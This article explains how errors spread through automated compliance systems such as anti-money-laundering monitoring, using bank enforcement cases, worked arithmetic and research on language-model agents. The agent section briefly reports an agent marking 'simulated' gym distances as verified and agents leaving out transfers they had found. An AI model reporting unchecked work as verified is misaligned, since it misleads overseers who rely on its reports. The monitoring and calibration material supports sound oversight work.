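# How errors spread unnoticed through automated compliance systems, and how human supervision catches them

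## What automated compliance systems decide and where people check them

An automated compliance system is software that helps decide whether a case breaks a rule. The case may be a payment, a customer, a claim for housing benefit or a garage's repair invoice, and the rule may come from a statute, a regulator or the organisation's own policy. Banks, insurers and public agencies use such systems because they handle far more cases than their staff could read. Usually the software selects cases first, and people then examine some of them. Human supervision here means that people check the software's decisions, including decisions to leave a case alone, and can change them.

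This section starts with checks for money laundering, the concealment of the criminal origin of money, because they are old, large and comparatively well described. A US bank that detects possible crime in its transactions must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), FinCEN received 4.8 million of these reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Banks review many more alerts, which are cases that the system has marked as possibly breaking a rule. According to *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 reports, or roughly one report for every 25 alerts.

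### One payment, from data feed to report

Suppose a furniture shop deposits $8,000 in cash on each of five days within two weeks, then wires $40,000 to a company abroad. The bank's core system records the deposits and the wire, and a data feed copies the records to the monitoring software. The feed is easy to overlook because nobody makes a judgement there. But if it leaves out a type of payment, or a field such as the recipient's country, the monitoring software cannot check the missing information.

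The software then applies its rules. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives typical rules, such as flagging cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000 or smaller deposits that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who want to avoid the report split their cash into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. The shop's deposits match both rules, so the software raises an alert. A bank whose only filter looked for more than $10,000 in cash in a day would have raised no alert, and FFIEC uses that filter as its example of a gap that a bank may need to close.

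The next step, automated triage, closes some alerts and passes others to people. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) describes how a European bank tested such a step in 2020 and 2021. Between 70 and 100 rules raised the alerts, and a machine-learning model gave those from some of the simpler rules a risk score from 1 to 100. The bank tried using the score in two ways. In the first, the lowest-scoring alerts closed automatically, which cut the investigators' workload by about 20%, and a dedicated team evaluated the closures. In the second, the model closed nothing, and the staff who plan the work used the score to assign the riskiest alerts first. The model was the same in both, but ordinary investigators would open low-scoring alerts only in the second. In the first, a scored alert goes to a person only if its score is above a threshold. If the shop's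 alert scores 12 and the threshold is 15, the case ends there unless the team that checks closures reopens it.

Suppose the alert scores 40 and an analyst opens it. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), an alert typically contains the rule or score that triggered it, the surrounding transactions, the customer's file, the bank's policies and any earlier cases. The analyst can dismiss the alert if the activity is explainable, for example if the shop held a closing-down sale and paid a supplier. The analyst can also keep the account under watch or escalate the alert for deeper investigation. At the European bank, more specialised teams took the escalated alerts and could combine several into one case. This is one reason why the ratio of reports to alerts does not measure how many alerts were justified.

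An authorized person or committee then makes the final decision on whether to file. The bank must file within 30 days of detecting facts that justify a report, or within 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. Nobody at the bank may tell the customer about the report.

People check at several points, but nearly all of them come after the alert. Even without an alert, a cashier who finds the deposits odd can refer the account to the compliance department, and a police inquiry can prompt a review. FFIEC counts both among the ordinary ways of identifying unusual activity. They are also useful to a supervisor because neither depends on the data feed or the rules having worked.

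Other kinds of compliance check follow much the same sequence of data, flag, selection and human review. In sanctions screening, software compares the names of customers and payees with official lists, a near match raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether it is the same person. The two are almost never the same person; the banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey reported true matches at a median rate of 0.00004%, or four in ten million. A benefits agency may compare claims with wage or address records, flag discrepancies and have a caseworker decide whether to stop a payment. An insurer may score incoming claims, pay most of them automatically and send the rest to a claims handler. The harm from a mistake differs a good deal between these settings. A household that wrongly loses a benefit, for example, feels it within weeks.

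### Rules, scores, learned models and agents

Four types of system do this work. A fixed rule flags every case that meets a set condition, such as cash above a certain sum within a certain number of days. A statistical score adds up weighted factors, such as the customer's line of business and the destination of the money, and the organisation picks a threshold. A learned model also produces a score, but it uses past cases to determine how to weight and combine the factors. The European bank's model was a random forest, a learned model that pools the votes of many small decision trees. The newest type, the language-model agent, uses a large language model to look up records, read documents and write a recommendation.

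Organisations often stack these types, and replacing one layer with a better one does not fix faults in the layers before it. In the European bank, for example, the learned model scored only alerts that the fixed rules had already raised, so it could discard a good alert but could not recover a transaction that the rules had missed.

Banks are starting to use AI agents. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports the Omaha bank's claim that agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering. FIS (2026), a supplier of banking software, announced an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model that gathers evidence on money laundering alerts and leaves every decision to the investigator. FIS plans to evaluate it by cost per case, low-value manual work and review time. None of these measures would show whether the agent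 failed to look up an account, and skipping relevant records also shortens the investigation.

*AMLBench* (2026) provides better evidence on what agents leave out. It tested an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 24 real cases of laundering through cryptocurrency. The agent's searches retrieved about 85% of the relevant transfers on average, and all of them in 14 cases. The agent then had to select which transfers to submit as part of the case. In the AscendEX case, it found 94% of the 1,389 relevant transfers but submitted only 70% of them, so it had found most of the missing transfers and left them out. An investigator who received only that submission would have seen few errors in it, because 96% of the transfers it contained were relevant. In another case, the agent submitted all 51 relevant transfers along with 282 irrelevant ones.

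Many of the documented failures of automated compliance involve fixed rules or scores. Their age probably explains this as much as their quality, since organisations have used them for decades and a failure can take years to become public. Several lessons from these failures also apply to learned models. No system can flag a transaction that never reached it. When a threshold decides which cases people see, a badly placed one hides the same kind of case every time. Reviewers also have the same limits of time and attention whichever type of system produced the alert.

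A fixed filter and a learned model can both miss structuring, but for different reasons. The $10,000 filter misses split deposits because someone chose that threshold. A learned model can miss them if its training examples were mostly large and obvious cases, as the compliance software firm Alessa points out in FinTech Global's *Are false negatives a silent threat inside AI-powered compliance?*. In effect, the model treats deposits under $10,000 as safe.

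The method of finding the cause carries over less well. Anyone can read the filter, see the gap and list the customers it affected. A learned model has no readable rule, so the bank has to find the gap by running known cases through the model or checking what it let pass. Language-model agents add another difficulty because they give reasons for their outputs. Torres and colleagues warn that a plausible but incorrect rationale can influence a decision before anyone verifies it, and that the risk grows with automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough independent checking. They built a triage system that must cite evidence for each claim and tested it on synthetic data. Its citations were valid 98% of the time, but its escalation decisions scored 0.62 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect performance.

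### False positives, false negatives and unnoticed failures

A false positive is a case the system flagged although nothing was wrong. A false negative is a case the system or a reviewer should have flagged or escalated but did not. *AMLgentex* (2025), a paper on simulating money-laundering data for research, attributes false negatives to monitoring systems that miss transactions and investigators who wrongly close cases. Automated triage, which takes place between monitoring and investigation, is a third source.

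Compliance departments know a lot about their false positives because analysts spend time reviewing them, and the cost appears in the budget. According to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a research review, false positives can make up more than 98% of all alarms. Banks tolerate them partly because failing to report something is riskier for the bank. In *Testimony of John Court* (2026), Court told a US House subcommittee on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute that penalties for inadvertent omissions give banks strong incentives to report too much. The institute has an interest in saying this because it wants lighter reporting rules, but the incentive is real.

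False negatives are much harder to notice because, as the tax compliance firm Comply Exchange told FinTech Global, "there's no alert to question or investigate". Card fraud victims see a strange charge and call the bank, but money laundering has no direct victim, so it can go undetected for longer, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* notes. The 30-day filing deadline does not expose missed cases either, because it starts to run only once a review has found the activity suspicious. An alert closed in triage therefore never shows up as an overdue report. Even a human dismissal may leave little record, because under guidance that FinCEN issued in October 2025, US banks need not document a decision not to file.

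An unnoticed failure is an error that produces no signal in the system's normal operation. Most false negatives in laundering checks are unnoticed failures, but some come to light when police ask about a customer whose alert the bank had closed. A false positive can also go unnoticed if the bank files a report, because the customer never hears of the report and cannot object to it. Among the surveyed banks that kept such records, a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, and the lack of an inquiry does not show whether a report was right or wrong.

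*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) gives some idea of how much can go unnoticed. It compared a rule-based system with a learned model for finding money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts. With the model, the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, and the share that proved useful rose from 61% to over 89%. That is about 130 useful alerts a month under the rules and about 270 under the model. If the two periods are comparable, the rules had been missing well over a hundred cases a month, even though a 61% yield would have looked excellent by industry standards. The number of cases the new model misses is also unknown, because the share of useful alerts doesn't count missed cases.

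### An invented bank

The bank in this example is invented so that all the errors can be seen at once, and its figures are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Its monitoring software raises 200,000 alerts a year. Automated triage closes 180,000 of them, and analysts examine the other 20,000.

| Invented bank, one year | Alerts | Merit a report | Reported | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed by triage | 180,000 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
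| Examined by analysts | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Total | 200,000 | 2,900 | 1,600 | 1,300 |

The bank reports only 1,600 of 2,900 reportable cases, or 55%, although each step looks respectable on its own. Triage is wrong in only 0.5% of its closures, but it closes so many alerts that these errors account for more than two thirds of the missed cases. The analysts recognise 1,600 of the 2,000 reportable cases they examine, a catch rate of 80%. (Catch rate is the share of errors that reviewers detect among the cases they examine; here the error would be to let a reportable case go.) Even perfect analysts would raise the bank's result only to 2,000 of 2,900, or 69%, because of limited coverage. Coverage is the share of the system's decisions that a person examines, which at this bank is 10% of alerts.

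The example relies more heavily on automatic closure than the one documented European case, where it removed about a fifth of the investigators' work rather than nine tenths of the alerts. But the example also understates the number of missed cases, because the 2,900 includes only cases that raised an alert and leaves out any that the rules or the data feed missed before triage began. A real bank would also lack two of the columns in the table. Its managers would know that triage had closed 180,000 alerts and that analysts had examined 20,000 and reported 1,600, but they would not know about the 900 or the 400 without further checks.

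## How one error spreads through a chain of decisions

The invented bank's table counts each missed case at the step that let it go, but the mistake behind it may have entered much earlier. If the data feed drops the destination country of the furniture shop's $40,000 wire, an analyst may dismiss the alert as an ordinary domestic payment. The analyst has then read the file correctly but reached the wrong result. Error propagation occurs when one error passes into later steps, other decisions or future versions of the system.

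Errors spread in five main ways. Input data are lost or changed in transit. One defect repeats in every case it affects. Later steps rely on an early output that nobody checks again. A check uses the same data or model as the system it checks. Cases that the system closed without human review are used to train its next version.

### Mapping the chain

A useful map traces each piece of information from the final decision back to the system that first recorded it. The furniture shop's case passes through six steps.

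| Step | An error that can enter here | Where it goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | A type of payment or a field drops out | Every later step works without it |
| Customer file | The customer's risk rating is out of date | The rating sets how closely the bank watches the account |
| Monitoring rules | A rule miscounts, or cannot match a name | No alert exists, so triage and analysts have nothing to examine |
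| Automated triage | The model scores a harmful pattern too low | The alert closes, and the closure may become a training example |
| Analyst | The analyst overlooks a record or accepts a weak explanation | The note on file influences how colleagues read the next alert |
| Filing decision | The committee relies on an incomplete summary | The report is missing, late or incomplete |

Besides the steps and the connections between them, a map of the decision chain should mark every point where a value changes form, such as a currency conversion, a match between two records or a default that fills a blank field. It should name the person who would notice if a record failed to arrive. It should also show which data each check reads, because a check that reads only the previous step's output cannot find a fault in the original data.

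*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way of recording failures in AI agents that would also suit a bank. The record for each error covers where it began, which later steps reused it, what evidence contradicted it, who noticed it, and whether the response removed the error or only changed what happened next. A supervisor can also fill in these entries for possible errors before they happen. If nobody can say who would notice an error, it is likely to become an unnoticed failure.

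### Missing and altered data

UBS Financial Services, the US brokerage of the Swiss bank UBS, shows how one data feed can contain many small faults. In December 2018 FinCEN fined it $14.5 million, partly because its software could not properly monitor wires in foreign currency. The brokerage expected to have a new system by mid-2019 but did not switch it on until March 2021, and the new system also had faults. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) found that the brokerage had not properly monitored more than 61,500 foreign currency wires, worth over $10.5 billion, between January 2019 and June 2023. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, counted more than 60,000. FinCEN's new penalty was $125 million.

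Retail accounts could hold only dollars, so the brokerage converted the money whenever a customer sent or received foreign currency. The old software recorded the dollars entering or leaving the account, but not the other party or their country.

The new software could use that information, but often did not receive it. The brokerage had connected it to a partial data feed instead of the complete end-of-day feed. In a one-month sample, more than 5% of foreign currency wires never reached the software, and roughly another 12% arrived without some of the other party's details. Payment staff had also shortened a label on certain wires from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", which kept those wires out. The brokerage stored the other party's details separately, with no unique identifier to link them to the wire. It therefore relied on a complicated matching procedure, which could fail if someone had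 rounded up the exchange rate.

None of this produced an error message. Until December 2022 the brokerage had no exception queue, a list of records that the software could not process. When wires were missing, it looked to anyone watching the monitoring software as if there had simply been fewer that day.

Missing data can also turn into wrong data. Before April 2019, a separate UBS report on cross-border dollar wires gave a moderate risk rating to any wire whose destination country the software could not recognise. A wire to a high-risk country could get a lower rating because the software could not read its address. If the field had been left blank, the reader would at least have known that something was missing.

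The staff did come across clues, because the brokerage's manual report for monitoring commodities accounts sometimes picked up wires from other accounts by accident. No other system was monitoring those wires properly, but investigators closed the resulting alerts as "generated in error" or outside the report's scope, and nobody checked whether the wires were being monitored elsewhere.

The brokerage filed dozens of suspicious activity reports years late, covering hundreds of these transactions. In one report, it could not name the sender of a wire because too much time had passed. The Securities and Exchange Commission put the number higher, finding that the late reports covered thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $250 million, according to Finance Magnates' *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case*.

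FinCEN attributed the long delay to the fact that no group at UBS was responsible for mapping data lineage, which means following each piece of data from its original source to the system that uses it. The most basic lineage test takes little work. Each day, someone compares the number and value of wires in the payment system with those in the monitoring software and investigates any difference. This would have exposed the partial feed and the changed label, but not wires that arrived with details missing. Finding those requires a separate count of blank and default values.

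### One defect in every case

Even with a complete data feed, screening can miss matches if the matching rule has a defect. Bank of America's sanctions screening tool could not identify possible matches to listed people with multiple or multi-part surnames. According to *Enforcement Information for July 24, 2014* (2014) from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers US sanctions, at least one compliance official knew of the defect by October 2006, but the bank did not fix it until February 2009. The bank paid about $16.6 million to settle 213 apparent violations, which consisted of 208 transactions totaling about $91,000 and five accounts that it had failed to block properly.

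Three of the sanctioned customers accounted for 116 of the transactions, or about 39 each. A filter that missed half of all matches at random would almost certainly have caught each customer within a few payments. But a defective rule processes the same name the same way every time, so repeated payments do not make it more likely to catch the customer.

The errors probably did not fall evenly across customers either, because double surnames are standard in Spanish-speaking countries and the sanctions in this case targeted international drug traffickers. An overall accuracy figure would not have shown this, since a name filter can be right about 99.99% of all customers and still miss every listed person with a two-part surname. A test therefore has to include each kind of name on the list. In this case, running a handful of known two-part names through the tool would have been enough to reveal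 the error.

UBS had a similar defect in its manual report. Staff ran code in a spreadsheet to flag households whose foreign currency wires exceeded $300,000 in a month. For about two years, the code undercounted the wires and compared the wrong totals with the threshold, so hundreds of transactions that should have raised an alert did not. This is a separate risk from setting the threshold badly.

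### Early outputs that later steps rely on

Some outputs remain in use long after the decision that produced them. For example, a bank assigns each new customer a risk rating, which then determines how closely the bank monitors that customer.

In 2008 UBS opened an account for a professor at a US institution and rated him low-risk. In 2013 he moved to Russia to join a government-supported technical university. UBS did not register the change for more than eight years. Low-risk customers were exempt from periodic reviews, so the rating removed the check most likely to correct it.

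Meanwhile, more than $2 million arrived from an account in his name at a bank in Russia. Two of the transfers raised alerts, but staff closed both because public reports that he worked at the Russian university explained the transfers. The same reports contradicted the customer file, but nobody updated it. He also added a Russian phone number in 2019 and later logged in repeatedly from Russia. UBS reported his transactions in July 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine led it to review customers with ties to Russia.

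The two investigators' decisions could each look reasonable in isolation, but the path back from the alert to the rating failed. A map of the decision chain should include a path back to any output that reduces later checking, so that someone who learns a fact contradicting the earlier decision has a duty to reopen it.

### The same problem in AI agents

A language-model agent can go through a similar sequence in minutes, looking something up, drawing a conclusion and basing its next steps on it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by agents attempting tasks on a computer's command line. In half of the runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs could no longer recover, and the first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16.

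The most common cause, at 31%, was a false premise, meaning an unverified assumption about the task or its surroundings. In one run, an agent tried to enter a project folder and received no output. Failure looked the same as success, as it had with the missing wires at UBS, and the agent continued as if the command had worked, building an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23.

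In November 2026, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own records contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent mentioned the evidence. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that kept the mistaken belief.

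A language model annotated the 95 runs, and the researchers have not yet measured how well it agrees with human annotators. They compared its findings with existing human labels in 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of them, although the labels answer a slightly different question. A sample of failures also cannot show how often agents correct themselves. Zhao and colleagues looked at successful runs too, and in 71% of those the agent had recovered from at least one error. The agents in both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so neither study shows how often current agents fail.

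Errors may well take longer to become visible in compliance work than in software, which usually fails a test or prints an error message sooner or later. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that agents work best where a program can verify their output and errors surface quickly, and struggle more in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can judge the result. A money laundering investigation is closer to law in this respect.

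Dividing the work among several agents gives an error more ways to spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and measured how many other agents adopted it. In a chain, the statement spread from one agent to the next. When several agents passed it to the same agent, the repetition made that agent more likely to adopt it. Human investigators can be misled in the same way when three documents agree on an address because all three copied it from one faulty record.

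It is less clear how much this damages the final results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task set in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, with equal computing budgets for single agents and teams. They report an error amplification of 17.2 times when agents worked independently and their outputs were simply joined, and 4.4 times when a coordinating agent checked the work.

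The factors of 17 and four are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. A single agent completed 46.6% of the tasks and independent agents completed 37.0%, so the failure rate rose by a factor of about 1.2, from 53.4% to 63.0%. Teams with a coordinator completed 46.3%, almost the same as a single agent. After the researchers controlled for other differences between the systems, error amplification alone did not significantly predict performance.

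The type of task made a larger difference. Teams did 57% to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which they could divide into separate searches. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, they did 39% to 70% worse. A bank might therefore gain from having several agents search different records at once, but it has less reason to split a chain of dependent judgements among them.

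### What the arithmetic assumes about checks

Long chains need checks because even rare errors at each step add up. Suppose each of the six steps in the map is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and no later step corrects an earlier one. All six steps are then right in 0.99⁶, or 94.1%, of cases. The other 5.9% end in a wrong result, which is about 11,700 out of 200,000 cases.

If each step has a check that catches 80% of its errors, the rate of uncaught errors at each step falls from 1% to 0.2%. The chance of a wrong result then falls to 1 − 0.998⁶, or about 1.2%, which is about 2,400 cases.

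But the 80% holds only if the check can detect the errors. Suppose half of each step's errors come from a faulty source that the check also uses. The check catches none of those and 80% of the rest, so each step leaves an uncaught error in 0.6% of cases, and 3.5% of cases end in a wrong result.

| Six steps, each 99% right | Errors left per step | Cases with a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1% | 5.9% |
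| Checks catch 80% of all errors | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Half the errors come from a source the checks share | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| All the errors come from a source the checks share | 1% | 5.9% |

The bank could easily believe it was in the second row when it was in the third. If it tested its checks only with visible errors, it would measure a catch rate of 80% in both cases.

An early error passes several checks, but the later ones may add nothing if all of them read the same wrong field. By contrast, six independent checks that each miss 20% of errors would all miss the same error only about once in 15,600 times.

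Shared causes can also affect the steps themselves, where they lower the total error rate instead of raising it. If one missing field makes all six steps fail in the same 1% of cases, only 1% of results are wrong instead of 5.9%. But the same kind of customer gets the wrong result every time, and repeating the process doesn't correct it.

UBS's monthly reports on its new monitoring model found no problem with the model's performance, but they relied on the same data as the model. Nobody had compared that data with the source, so the reports could not reveal a wire that had never reached the model. Human judgements can share a source too. When the brokerage decided that a Russian billionaire no longer counted as politically exposed, a status that calls for closer scrutiny, it adopted the reasoning of another UBS company, so its assessment was not independent.

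A language model that checks another model's work can miss errors that it would also make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

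Those models are now more than a year old, but newer work supports the same conclusion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of automated judge. The two types tended to make the same errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing cases from one type to the other helped little. The study did not establish why the errors overlapped. Some may come from rules that every judge applies too literally, or from disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers.

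Buying the triage model and the checking model from different suppliers therefore does not show that a bank's checks are independent. A high rate of agreement between the models does not prove that both are right, either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that methods for estimating error without known answers typically assume independent errors and break down when models share errors. The bank needs to test both models on cases with known answers and count how often both get the same case wrong.

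Giving the checker information that the first system did not use, or used badly, may help more than changing the supplier. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model monitor agents' runs and predict whether each run was already beyond recovery. The monitor detected 18% of failures when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the task's main requirements. For failures in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement, detection rose from 3% to 22%. The monitor still missed most failures and rarely flagged one while recovery was still possible.

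### Closed cases that become training labels

The last mechanism carries an error from one version of a system into the next. A learned model needs examples with known outcomes, called labels. A bank can take these from its records by counting reported cases as suspicious and closed cases as clean. But if an alert was closed without anyone opening it, its true outcome is unknown. This is called the selective labels problem, because the system's own decisions determine which cases get a reliable label.

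If the invented bank labels every alert it did not report as clean, its 1,300 missed cases enter the training data with the wrong label. Analysts had looked at 400 of them, but the other 900 are labeled clean only because the old model gave them low scores.

A whole pattern can disappear in two rounds. Suppose that student accounts that receive money and pass it on the same day raise 1,000 alerts a year, and 100 of these should be reported. Triage closes 900 of the alerts, including 90 reportable ones. Analysts open the remaining 100 and recognise eight of the ten reportable cases among them. The bank's records now show eight suspicious cases in 1,000 alerts, or 0.8%, although the true share is 10%.

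That 0.8% equals the bank's average of 1,600 reports from 200,000 alerts. Since only the riskiest tenth of alerts goes to a person, a model that learned from these records would probably close all 1,000 alerts. The next year's records would then show no suspicious cases of this kind.

A test on the same records would not expose the problem. A model that closed all 1,000 alerts would appear to make only eight mistakes, for an accuracy of 99.2%, when it had missed 100 reportable cases. The bank could leave unopened alerts out of the training data, which would avoid the 900 false labels but not supply true ones. The new model would then learn only from alerts that the old model had ranked as risky, and its scores for all other alerts would be guesses.

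How quickly this happens depends on whether corrections arrive from outside. Card fraud victims provide corrections when they complain, but money laundering cases seldom get any. People can cause the same problem by closing cases for poor reasons. A model trained on the UBS investigators' decisions would have treated the stray foreign currency wires as harmless, although the investigators had decided only that the wires belonged in a different report.

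Invented figures can show how the loop works, but not how large its effect is at a real bank. To measure that, the bank has to determine the true outcomes of closed alerts itself. A team like the one that evaluated the European bank's automatic closures can supply the missing labels if it examines a random sample of closed alerts and the bank adds the team's findings to the training data.

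## Deciding which cases a person sees

A bank can learn what it has been missing by examining a sample of closed alerts, but it still has to decide which of the next day's alerts a person will open. A routing rule determines whether a case goes to a person or is left to the software. Organisations mostly use one of four routing rules, or a mixture of them.

| Routing rule | Cases a person sees | Errors it tends to leave alone |
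|---|---|---|
| Review everything | All of them | Those that hurried reviewers overlook |
| Review above a threshold | Those with a high score | Harmful cases that score low |
| Review when the model is uncertain | Those where the model reports low confidence | Confident errors |
| Review by consequence | Those where a mistake would do most harm | Frequent errors that each do little harm |

Many banks still review every alert. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) describes laundering checks as overwhelmingly manual, with an analyst opening each alert. If a review costs $40, the invented bank would spend $8 million a year reviewing all 200,000 alerts, compared with $800,000 for the 20,000 it reviews now. If analysts still caught 80% of reportable cases, they would find 720 of the 900 that triage now closes, at an extra cost of $10,000 each. Their catch rate might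 fall, because only one in 200 of the extra alerts would be reportable, compared with one in ten of those they review now.

A threshold is cheaper, and anyone can check whether the software applied it. But organisations often set it according to their staffing budget. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) notes that they tune thresholds to limit alerts to a number their investigators can handle. A threshold set this way may have little to do with how many reportable cases fall below it.

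### What a review is worth

A better way to set the threshold is to compare the cost of looking with the expected cost of not looking. Suppose that a review costs $40 and a missed reportable case costs $10,000, counting fines, later repair work and harm to others. If an alert has a probability *p* of being reportable, closing it unseen costs *p* × $10,000 on average. The bank should send the alert to a person when

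*p* × cost of a miss > cost of a review.

With these figures, the break-even probability is 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%, so an alert with a 1 in 250 chance of being reportable is just worth opening. An alert that is 99% likely to be innocent is well above break-even, because it has a 1% chance of being reportable. This surprises people who are used to models changing their answer at 50%.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every reportable case. If they catch only 80%, a review prevents only 80% of the expected loss, and the break-even rate rises to 40 ÷ (0.8 × 10,000), or 0.5%. That is the share of reportable cases among the invented bank's closed alerts, which is why each extra case found cost $10,000. The bank would therefore gain nothing overall by reviewing all its closed alerts, but the share of reportable cases varies widely between groups of alerts. The closed alerts included 900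 from student accounts that passed money on the same day, and 10% of those were reportable. Reviewing these 900 would cost $36,000 and find 72 cases, at $500 each. Among the other 179,100 closed alerts, the share is 0.45%, just below the break-even rate.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on computer security alerts, uses a slightly different formula. It divides the cost of a false positive by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative, so it counts the cost of the review only when the alert turns out to be harmless. With costs of $40 and $10,000, the result is 0.398% instead of 0.4%.

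The ratio between the two costs matters far more than the choice of formula. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* uses ratios of 10 and 25, which it presents as plausible values, not estimates. The security paper's formula converts these to thresholds of 9.1% and 3.8%, about 23 and 10 times the 0.4% that follows from a ratio of 250. A bank that cannot agree on the cost of a miss should at least calculate the threshold for several possible costs and see how many cases people would have to review at each.

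The calculation also works backwards. If the bank has only enough analysts to review alerts above 2%, it is acting as if a miss cost $2,000, because 40 ÷ 0.02 = 2,000. Managers may have accepted this figure by approving the staffing plan, even if they would never put it in writing.

Routing by consequence applies the same rule, but with a different cost for each case. An alert with a 0.1% chance of hiding a $100,000 loss has an expected cost of $100, while one with a 1% chance of hiding a $2,000 loss has an expected cost of $20. The first deserves a review and the second does not, but a threshold on probability alone would select the second.

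A system with high accuracy can still fail this test. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) evaluated AIDA, a language-model system that investigates security alerts and dismisses those it finds harmless. AIDA passed 18.4% of alerts on for investigation. Of those it dismissed, 99.3% were harmless and 0.7% were attacks. If each missed attack cost $10,000, the expected loss per dismissed alert would be $70, so a $40 review would be worthwhile even for an average dismissal.

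AIDA's seven misses were also spread unevenly across alert types. It caught 93 of 94 alerts about attackers scanning WordPress sites, but missed all three about attackers scanning for network services. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they justify sending that type of alert to a person until someone has tested AIDA on more of them.

### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule requires a probability, but most compliance software produces a score. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 2% of the alerts it gives a 2% chance of being reportable should prove reportable. A score of 40 out of 100 can't be read as a probability until someone has checked what share of alerts with that score were reportable.

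Transpara, a program that checks mammograms for signs of breast cancer, gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. A 7 therefore means only that the image looks more suspicious than about six tenths of the others. The supplier separately publishes expected cancer rates for three broader bands. According to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, these are 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations at low risk, 4 at intermediate risk and 167 at elevated risk.

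A clinic can apply the cost rule to those rates. The intermediate rate, 0.4%, would be the break-even rate if a reading cost $40 and a missed cancer cost $10,000. A missed cancer surely costs more. At $200,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.02%, so even the low-risk band, at 0.025%, would need a human reader.

A bank can build the same kind of table by grouping past alerts by score and having people establish the true outcome of some alerts in every group, including those that triage closed. It should repeat this for each important type of customer and payment, because a model could be right about closed alerts on average and still be wrong by a factor of 20 about one pattern, such as the student accounts.

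Calibration also depends on how common the offence is. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* tested a model on data in which 20% of accounts were suspicious. At one setting, the model flagged 60% of the suspicious accounts and 15% of the innocent ones, so half of the flagged accounts were suspicious. According to the paper, suspicious accounts are far rarer in real data. If only 1% of accounts were suspicious and the two detection rates stayed the same, about 4% of the flagged accounts would be suspicious. If a supplier quoted the 50% from its test data and a bank used it in the cost rule, the bank would overestimate the risk more than tenfold.

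The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a bank moves into riskier business, the same low score may correspond to a much higher probability than before, but the system will keep closing alerts that score below the threshold.

### When the model is sure and wrong

Routing by uncertainty sends a case to a person when the model reports low confidence in its answer. It suits language-model agents, which can output a confidence level with each recommendation. But it cannot distinguish a confident error from a confident correct answer, so nobody reviews either.

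*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked at how an AI system had scored the mammograms for 1,254 breast cancers, and found that 26 had received the lowest possible score. If only doubtful examinations had gone to radiologists, none of the 26 would have been sent. But screening had detected only three of them. The other 23 appeared between screenings, after human reading had also not led to a diagnosis, so routing a case to a person helps only if that person can see what the model missed.

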